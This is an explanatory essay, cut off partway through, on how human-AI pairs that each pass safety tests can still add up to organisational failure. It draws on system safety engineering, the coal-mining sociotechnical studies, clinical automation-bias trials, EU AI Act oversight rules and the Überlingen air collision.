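# How safe human-AI pairs can still add up to organisational failure

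## What a safe human-AI pair is, and what it means for an organisation to fail

Organisations usually check an AI tool one user at a time, and treat it as safe if each person working with it does a given task well enough. An organisation can pass this check for every member of staff and still cause harm that it should have prevented. Two older fields help explain how: system safety engineering, which aviation and other hazardous industries use to prevent accidents, and sociotechnical research, which began in British coal mines around 1950.

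A hypothetical hospital group has 100 clinicians, who all use the same AI triage assistant to sort patients by urgency. Each clinician handles 40 cases a day with the assistant, so the group handles 4,000. On average, each clinician-assistant pair assigns the wrong urgency in one case in 1,000. A pair therefore makes an error about once every 25 working days, while the group averages four errors a day.

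### Pairs, standards and failures

A human-AI pair is one person and the AI tool that person uses for a defined task. The hospital group has 100 pairs, even though all the clinicians use the same software. The error rate of one in 1,000 is for the clinician and the assistant working together. The assistant alone may err more often, with the clinician catching some of its mistakes, or a hurried clinician may overrule a correct suggestion.

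The pair-level standard is the performance and safety requirement that the hospital tests a single pair against. It might be a maximum error rate, or a rule for when to override the tool, such as "see any patient with chest pain at once, whatever urgency the assistant suggests". A pair is safe if it meets an adequate standard for its task, in conditions like those of the test. The conditions matter because, as the engineer Missy Cummings concluded, nobody should assume that a system developed for one context will work in another. Her example, in the National Academies workshop proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), is Cruise, a company that expanded its self-driving car service to San Francisco without training the cars enough on articulated buses.

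An organisational failure is a serious harm or loss that the organisation as a whole should have prevented. One wrong urgency rating is not yet an organisational failure, since a nurse may notice that someone in the waiting room is getting worse. The hospital group fails when patients die or suffer lasting injury because nothing it had in place caught the problem in time. Which losses count as failures is partly a matter of agreement. In *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare and other complex systems, the engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Cummings likewise called safety a social construct, an agreed level of acceptable risk. So the hospital group has to write down which losses it means to prevent before anyone can judge whether it prevents them.

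People, tools, rules and incentives make up a sociotechnical system, and researchers study them together because each changes how the others work. In a case from the same National Academies workshop, a call centre automated its easy calls to save effort. The staff then had only hard calls, without the rest the easy ones had given them, and their stress and anxiety rose. This would have happened even if the automation had handled every easy call perfectly.

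### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

"Safety is a system property, not a component property," Leveson wrote in the earlier book *Engineering a Safer World*, in a passage included in *System safety engineering* (2014). The simplest argument for this separates safety from reliability. Someone who fires a reliable gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, harms nobody. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is dangerous, even though the gun is just as reliable there. In Leveson's terms, safety depends on context and reliability does not, so no test of the gun alone could show whether firing it is safe.

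Testing the parts and adding up the results is still the normal way to analyse a complicated thing, and it often works. According to Leveson, this approach assumes that the separate analyses can be combined to describe the whole, that taking the whole apart does not distort the property being studied, and that the interactions among the parts are simple and fully known. A hospital mostly does not meet these assumptions. For example, shortening queues in the emergency department may cause trouble in the wards that admit the patients. A triage assistant that helped every clinician work faster could have that effect even if all its ratings were correct.

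The parts still matter. Leveson presents the system view as an addition to the study of components, and a hospital laboratory needs both. The laboratory can analyse a sample badly, which is a fault in one part, but a correct result can also fail to reach the physician, perhaps because it goes missing in the electronic health record. Leveson considers the communication problem harder to prevent. These examples show that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often that happens. The early coal-mining research gives a better sense of how large the effect can be because it included measurements.

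### The coal-mining studies

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London body that applied psychology and social science to working life, began its first field project in the newly nationalised British coal industry. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the institute, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. His 1951 paper with Ken Bamforth, a fellow at the institute and former miner, on the "longwall method of coal-getting" is the founding study of socio-technical systems research.

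Under the older method, small teams dug coal by hand from short faces. Each team did all the tasks itself and largely ran its own affairs. Mechanisation allowed a colliery to work one very long face. Men now worked far apart, on three different shifts, each with a single task, and no team could see the whole job. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a summary of the paper, describes morale problems, infighting, blame between groups and growing resistance, despite the gain in efficiency. Management also grew, because no manager could observe the whole operation any longer. Supervisors took over the coordination that the teams had once done themselves, and in Trist's account they became coercive.

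The paper left out what had drawn the two men to the subject. Bamforth had gone back to a former workplace in South Yorkshire and found miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, who had revived the self-governing team with newer equipment. Accidents and absence were low, and output was high. The regional coal board objected to any mention of this in print, arguing that such teams could never work on a longwall.

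Later research in Durham proved the board wrong. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, which worked the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, the colliery split 38 men into 14 groups and paid each group only for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as one team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts.

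| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Production cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Shifts lost to all absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67–78% | 95% |

The range in the last row depends on how much allowance one makes for the conventional face's poorer haulage.

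Cuttermen on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the next group, the fillers, to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers, who moved the conveyors forward on the following shift. Work outside the main tasks took up 32 per cent of the men's time at the face. Unavoidable causes accounted for 7 points of that, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. On the composite face, the total was under 1 per cent. The managers of the conventional face didn't know anything was wrong, and had recommended it to the researchers as "very normal and well established".

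Trist and colleagues claimed to have found the direction of the effect rather than its size. They had only one face of each kind, and they expected the best conventional faces to beat the worst composite ones. Pay, skills and teamwork also differed all at once, so their effects are hard to separate. It helps a little to compare the composite team with another that had the same equipment and pay agreement, but whose members tended to stick to one task and one place. The team that rotated freely did better, though only by 2 to 3 percentage points of the coal available. A gap that small suggests that much of the large difference in the table came from things the two composite teams had in common, including shared pay.

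This work produced the principle that designers should fit the social and technical sides of an organisation to each other, instead of perfecting the machinery and leaving people to adapt. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes how the principle spread in the 1960s and 1970s and declined afterwards, when firms turned to cost cutting and lean production. Researchers have since revived it for AI. Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie (2025), in *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*, reviewed 91 studies and traced many recurring problems to a poor match between a tool's design and the workplace it enters. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar view and add that a remedy for one risk can worsen another: a detailed explanation meant to help people check an AI system's output can tire them into accepting it. Both works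 synthesise other people's research. They make the sociotechnical account of AI failures plausible but contain no measurements comparable to those from Durham.

### Component failure and composition failure

An organisational failure is a composition failure if it would still have happened had every human-AI pair met an adequate pair-level standard. Otherwise, it is a component failure.

Suppose that one clinician in the hospital group accepts every suggestion without opening the patient's record, and so gets one case in 50 wrong. As a result, a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, waits all night. When the standard is an error rate, we can only estimate the probability that this was a component failure, because even a good pair sometimes errs. At a standard of one error in 1,000 cases, the clinician would have made a twentieth as many errors. There is therefore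 a 19 in 20 chance that a pair at the standard would have rated this patient correctly, so this is almost certainly a component failure.

Suppose that on a winter evening 30 clinicians each correctly refer one borderline patient to the same observation unit. The unit has 12 beds, and a patient deteriorates unseen in the corridor. This is a composition failure, because it happened even though none of the individual referrals was wrong.

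Whether the accident counts as a component failure depends on what counts as "adequate". An investigator could say afterwards that each clinician ought to have phoned the unit first to ask for a free bed. By that standard all 30 pairs fell short, so the accident becomes a component failure after all. An investigator could do the same after any accident, since one can always think of an instruction that would have prevented it. In a 1999 report on complex systems, Peter Ladkin makes the related point that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. Similarly, the coal that the cuttermen left at the coal face could be called bad cutting or the natural product of 14 separate pay arrangements.

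The hospital must set the standard for a safe pair before the failure, and an assessor must be able to test it on one pair, using only the time and information that pair has. The phone call does badly on both conditions, because nobody had asked for it and a five-minute call on each of 40 cases would take more than three hours of a clinician's day. It might not have worked anyway, since 30 clinicians who phoned within the same few minutes could all have heard that beds were free. A system for reserving beds would have worked, but no single pair can supply one.

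A standard can also be too loose. If the hospital had allowed up to one error in 50, the careless clinician would have met the standard, and the sepsis case would have seemed to be no particular person's fault.

The purpose of the question is only to establish whether checking the pairs properly would have been enough. Leveson might object to asking it, since the systems approach rejects the idea of a root cause and investigators instead ask why the system's controls as a whole failed to prevent the loss. That objection is fair when it comes to blame. The sepsis patient went all night without a second look from anyone, which is a weakness of the hospital as well as of one clinician.

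Safe pairs might not be enough, for several reasons. Pairs can interact badly, as they did over the beds, especially under tight coupling, where one part's output reaches the next so fast, or with so little slack, that errors are hard to stop. Tight coupling is a central idea in normal accident theory, which holds that some systems make accidents unavoidable. The 100 clinicians can also share an error because they all rely on one assistant. This is an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms, and it exposes them to common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail at once from one shared cause. Staff may use workarounds, departures from the prescribed procedure that get the work done. Normal practice may drift towards danger through small steps that each seem reasonable. Senior clinicians who review doubtful cases may receive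 more of them than they can read. People may all see a problem and each leave it to someone else because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to act less when others could act. Workarounds and drift can lead to failures of either kind, since they may also pull a pair below a standard that it met when it was tested.

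## Checking whether the pairs are safe

It makes sense to test the pairs before studying the whole organisation, because testing them is much cheaper and an assessor who has not done so cannot tell a component failure from a composition failure. Suppose patients in the hospital group start coming to harm, and an inquiry blames crowded wards, poor communication and tired staff. "The system" is easy to blame because almost every accident involves a delay or a missed message somewhere. The inquiry may be right about these problems, but if each pair was getting one case in 200 wrong, instead of the one in 1,000 that the hospital believed, the group was making 20 errors a day rather than four, and calmer wards would have prevented few of them.

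### How to test a pair

A full test compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. The person's unaided results are the baseline for measuring what the tool changes. The AI's results show which cases it gets wrong, and so where the person has to act as a safeguard.

Checking whether a pair is safe requires the AI's own answers, because without them nobody can see how people behave when the AI is wrong. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for a clinic is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, and that contests between AI and physicians reveal little about real use. That comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether a tool helps, but it is not enough to check safety.

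People cannot judge the same case twice with a fresh mind. Experimenters can record a person's own answer, then show the AI's advice and let the person revise. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 46 physicians in dermatology. Experimenters can also randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. Recording an answer first gives a clean before-and-after comparison, but it may make the pair look better than it would in daily work, because it makes clinicians think about the case before they see the AI's suggestion, which in practice may be on the screen from the start.

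The AI's answers also need protecting from influence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's opinion. The transcripts suggested that the opinion had influenced its analysis anyway.

A standard of one error in 1,000 cases is hard to test directly. To be 95 per cent confident that a pair meets it, the hospital would have to watch the pair handle about 3,000 cases without an error, because a pair with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. At 40 cases a day, this would take 75 working days for each clinician.

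It is quicker to split the error rate into parts:

pair's error rate = (share of cases the AI gets wrong × share of those the person fails to correct) + (share the AI gets right × share of those the person spoils)

Suppose the triage assistant is wrong in one case in 100, and a clinician corrects nine in ten of its errors and never changes a correct rating to a wrong one. The pair's error rate is then 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. The hospital can estimate the assistant's error rate by running it on thousands of old cases with known outcomes. It needs the clinicians' time only to measure how often they correct the assistant's wrong ratings or change its correct ones to wrong ones. A random sample of 500 cases would contain about five of the assistant's errors, too few to estimate how often clinicians correct them, so the hospital should add cases that the assistant gets wrong. Around 100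 of these, mixed in with ordinary cases, would give a usable estimate.

A test packed with wrong advice may overstate how many errors people would catch on a normal day, because they will probably check more carefully once they notice that the advice is often wrong.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan by an AI agent. They worked either alone or with AI help, and for each item the researchers took the most common answer among three people. In one form of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model supplied three possible answers with short reasons, in random order.

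This help barely changed people's average accuracy, which was 62.5 per cent without it and 61.7 per cent with it. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. On the items that Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right about two-thirds of the time, so the small gain on many items nearly cancelled the large loss on the rest. A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, raised average accuracy to 64.5 per cent but cut accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

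This trade-off is bad for an organisation that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes. People also became worse at recognising unsafe detailed plans when they had help from either model. Their accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet and 84.9 per cent with Gemini. Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences as causal effects. They also identified the AI's errors from answers it gave alone, which may differ from the advice people saw, so the figures only approximately measure how people respond to wrong advice.

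The unaided people knew things that Sonnet did not. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. No practical method came close to this. Across 260 combinations of dataset and technique, automatic ways of choosing between the person's answer and the AI's averaged slightly worse than using the better of the two.

### Pairs compared with people and AI working alone

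Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They compared scores using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A g of −0.23 means that the pairs scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

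Overall, the pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, though clearly better than people alone. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in triage, pairs did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text, they did better (g = 0.19), although this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

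Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, people identified 81 per cent of birds correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

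Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results are now partly history. The same team has repeated the exercise for generative AI only, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, where AI agents search for new studies and extract the data. The results look much alike:

| Comparison (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval) | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
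| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a score for the AI alone, which the second comparison requires. The experiments in both analyses also varied greatly, so neither average predicts how a particular hospital's pairs will perform. Pairs did better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to test in future experiments.

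Clinical trials have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone. Everett and colleagues then had the AI compare its own assessment with the physician's and comment on the differences. In their trial of 70 physicians, those using conventional resources scored 75 per cent, those who consulted the AI after forming their own view scored 82, and those who used it from the start scored 85. The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the detailed results and 90 in the abstract, but the difference between the AI and the pairs was not significant. This way of working together therefore seems to close much of the gap between physicians and the AI, but the trial gave no evidence that the pairs scored higher on average than the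 AI alone.

Comparing a pair's average score with the AI's doesn't show whether the pair is safe enough, because average scores usually count a missed heart attack and a needlessly cautious rating as one error each. A clinician who slightly lowers the average but catches the AI's few lethal mistakes would be worth having, so the pair-level standard needs to set separate limits for the most serious errors.

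### Accepting wrong advice and checking less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong. A clinician shows it by reading a patient's record, seeing signs of sepsis and still accepting a "routine" rating. Complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works, as when a clinician has stopped opening the record. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces the distinction to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both by how people divide their attention.

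The physicians in the dermatology study improved their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65 per cent. If the hospital group's clinicians caught only 65 per cent of the triage assistant's errors, the group would make about 14 errors a day instead of four.

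Chanda and colleagues were most concerned by the effect of citations. When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not randomly assigned. Still, the citations, which are supposed to help people check an answer, seem to have made some of the errors more persuasive.

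Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group named the right top diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent in the group with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, accuracy on the other three must have been about 62 per cent. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.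 The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, in large part because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The equivalent figure was 0.2 per cent in a lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Both figures are shares of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right. Counted the same way, the dermatologists' 23 reversals come to 3 per cent. A low figure may mean that people resist bad advice, or only that the AI seldom gave any. A hospital needs to know the AI's error rate and the share of its errors that people accept, as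 separate numbers.

The most alarming rates come from tests where wrong advice was common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong that often. Still, the experiment shows that ten good suggestions can be enough to earn trust, and that experience only partly protects readers from wrong advice.

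People can also rely on AI too little. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose talk appears in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, described a study of 227 radiologists who were helped by an AI that outperformed most of them. They gave its output too little weight, and their accuracy did not improve on average. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic, although it does not show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

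Complacency is harder to measure, because a trial that records only final answers does not show whether anyone checked. The hospital could log how often clinicians open the record before accepting a rating, and for how long. It could also add known errors to the ratings during ordinary shifts, with a second person ready to catch them before they reach a patient. Timing would matter, because a clinician may check much more on the first case of the morning than on the fortieth.

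### What overseeing one system requires

A person can correct an AI tool only if the job allows it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. A triage clinician who can override the assistant only by filling in a two-page form has less power to intervene than the hospital's policy suggests.

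Faas and colleagues also had psychologists and computer scientists oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check there. Overseers can do this only if someone has already measured the AI's weaknesses.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also think checking individual outputs is not enough. Someone has to watch results in aggregate and change the tool or the task when a pattern appears, and someone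 has to enforce regulations and contracts. The hospital's clinicians can only check individual outputs, because no individual clinician sees the other 3,960 cases that day.

In the European Union, oversight of this kind is becoming a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of that part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

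- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it in any particular case
- stop the system safely

How much of this is required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

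The hospital's assistant would probably fall under these rules. The Act's Annex III includes emergency patient triage systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu), though RAPS reports that the Commission's draft guidelines say only that such systems "may qualify" as high-risk. The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as those covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late. It also softened a separate duty on organisations, from ensuring that staff understand AI to taking measures to support that understanding.

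Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no target for the share of the system's errors they should catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, judging by the physicians in Pakistan, whose course taught them to evaluate AI output critically. A hospital could give its clinicians an override button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and still need the pair test to find out whether they catch nine in ten errors or only six in ten.

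### What a passed test leaves unmeasured

Suppose the hospital group tests ten of its 100 clinicians with the triage assistant, and all ten meet the standard. Some of the other 90 may not. In the dermatology study, 37 physicians improved with AI, eight stayed the same and one got worse. If the tool makes one clinician in 46 worse, a random sample of ten will include no such clinician about four times in five. Even testing all 100 separately would not show whether they make their mistakes on the same patients, which is likely when they all receive the same wrong advice.

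Trials also tend to be short. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes, and those in the GPT-4 collaboration trial had an hour. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results cannot show what happens to learning or skill over time, and a clinician who has relied on the assistant for a year may have become worse at working without it. The supplier may also have replaced the model by then. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so the hospital would have to remeasure how many of them its clinicians catch.

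Higher volume also changes the task by leaving less time for each case. Physicians in the collaboration trial took between 10 and 12 minutes per case. An eight-hour day allows 12 minutes each for 40 cases, but 8 minutes each for 60. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger. Passing a safety check at 40 cases a day is therefore poor evidence that a pair is safe at 60.

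Finally, a test covers only the procedure that people followed during it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 70 physicians departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, even though they had a facilitator's help and the session lasted only an hour. The hospital's clinicians will use the assistant every day, mostly with nobody watching.

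## Finding hazards that no single pair controls

When a patient comes to one of the hospital group's emergency departments in the evening, several human-AI pairs may make decisions about their care before morning. One pair rates the urgency of the case, another finds a bed, and a third decides when a ward doctor should visit. Even if the group has tested every pair, it may not know how the pairs interact.

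Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can prevent accidents that arise from interactions between their parts. Engineers have developed ways to search for such hazards in advance, and the sociologists' debate is relevant to how much these searches can achieve.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, took the pessimistic side in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Other readings suggested the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they produced a situation that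 the operators could not understand while it was happening.

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. They are linear when they follow an expected sequence, as on an assembly line, where everyone can see which machine has jammed. A tightly coupled system has little slack and a fixed order of steps, while a loosely coupled one lets people pause, improvise or use a substitute.

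| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow thought accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Small failures are always occurring somewhere, and designers cannot foresee every way they might combine. Among 100 parts, there are 4,950 possible combinations of two failures and 161,700 of three. Tight coupling leaves no time to confer, so these systems need central control and drilled responses, but they also need to give people on the spot freedom to act, because only those people can work out what is going on in a complex system. Perrow thought that no organisation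 could provide both at once. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds more parts and interactions. He advised redesigning the most dangerous of these systems or, failing that, giving them up.

A hospital is usually complex but loosely coupled, meaning that its work has some slack. A patient can wait another hour, and a nurse who is unsure can telephone a colleague. That slack was gone on the winter evening when 30 clinicians referred patients to a 12-bed unit. Faster triage can also use up slack, so an assessor should judge how tightly coupled the hospital is on its busiest nights.

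### Organisations with very few accidents

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ought to have had such accidents but had not. They studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as a high-reliability organisation if the answer was in the tens of thousands.

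Staff in these organisations treated small errors as signs of a wider problem, trained continually and checked one another's work. Later researchers also described how these organisations avoided the conflict over control that Perrow had identified. People followed the chain of command in routine operation, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank.

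Critics complain that Perrow's theory is hard to test. It has no units for complexity or coupling, so an analyst who knows a system has had an accident may be inclined to place it in the dangerous corner of the table. If a nuclear plant runs for 40 years without an accident, a defender of the theory can reply that the accident is still to come. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and had no matched group of failed ones for comparison, so they could not tell which habits made the difference. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses behind an apparently excellent record that the book largely sides with Perrow.

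Perrow's theory better explains why competent people with working equipment still have accidents and why an extra safeguard can make matters worse, while high-reliability research better explains why organisations with similar technology have different records. Their practical advice is compatible. The hospital group could keep spare beds and reduce the number of handovers, as Perrow's theory implies, and also reward staff for reporting small surprises and let a junior nurse stop a transfer, as the high-reliability research suggests. But neither theory can identify which handover will go wrong.

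### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. A crew works with TCAS much as a clinician works with a triage assistant, although TCAS is not AI. The air traffic controller in Zurich worked with a radar system in a similar way.

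The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels, both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew is starting to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the captain obeys | |
| 29 | The crew acknowledges the controller and keeps descending | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
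| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain obeys | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Is dealing with another aircraft and does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

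Either instruction alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, showed that TCAS worked as designed in both aircraft and would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it accurately. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Together, the two instructions made both aircraft descend. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because no automatic link to the ground was in use and the Boeing's radio report coincided with a call from an Airbus on another frequency.

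Many other safeguards were already weakened. Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens with different scales and guiding in the late Airbus. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode for planned work, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know it was missing. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Their rules did not let them instruct the aircraft without first contacting Zurich.

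Überlingen is therefore hard to classify as either a component failure or a composition failure. The controller acted at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, which BFU found would certainly have prevented the accident. By that standard, it was a component failure. But BFU also judged that the controller could not safely do all the work that had fallen to one person, so it is doubtful that the standard was adequate for the job that night.

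The Tupolev crew's standard was unclear too. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, yet it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. Nobody could have properly tested whether the crew would choose the right instruction until someone had decided which took priority. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, and that controllers automatically receive the instructions TCAS gives pilots.

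Both theories can account for the accident. Those who agree with Perrow can point to a safety device that, in an unforeseen combination with a controller, helped bring two aircraft together, and those who favour the Berkeley view can point to how managers responded to an earlier warning. In May 2001 the same controller, also working alone, had let two aircraft come closer than the rules allowed. The company, Skyguide, responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but the fallback mode removed it on the night of the collision. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

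### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The investigators worked from flight recorders and radar data. A hospital that wants to find such a conflict before anyone dies needs another method, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Each process has a controller, such as a pilot, a computer or a department, and people can be harmed when that controller acts wrongly or fails to act.

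*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example of what STPA looks for. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them and drivers could not get them ashore. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, so a search for faulty parts would have found no cause.

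STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
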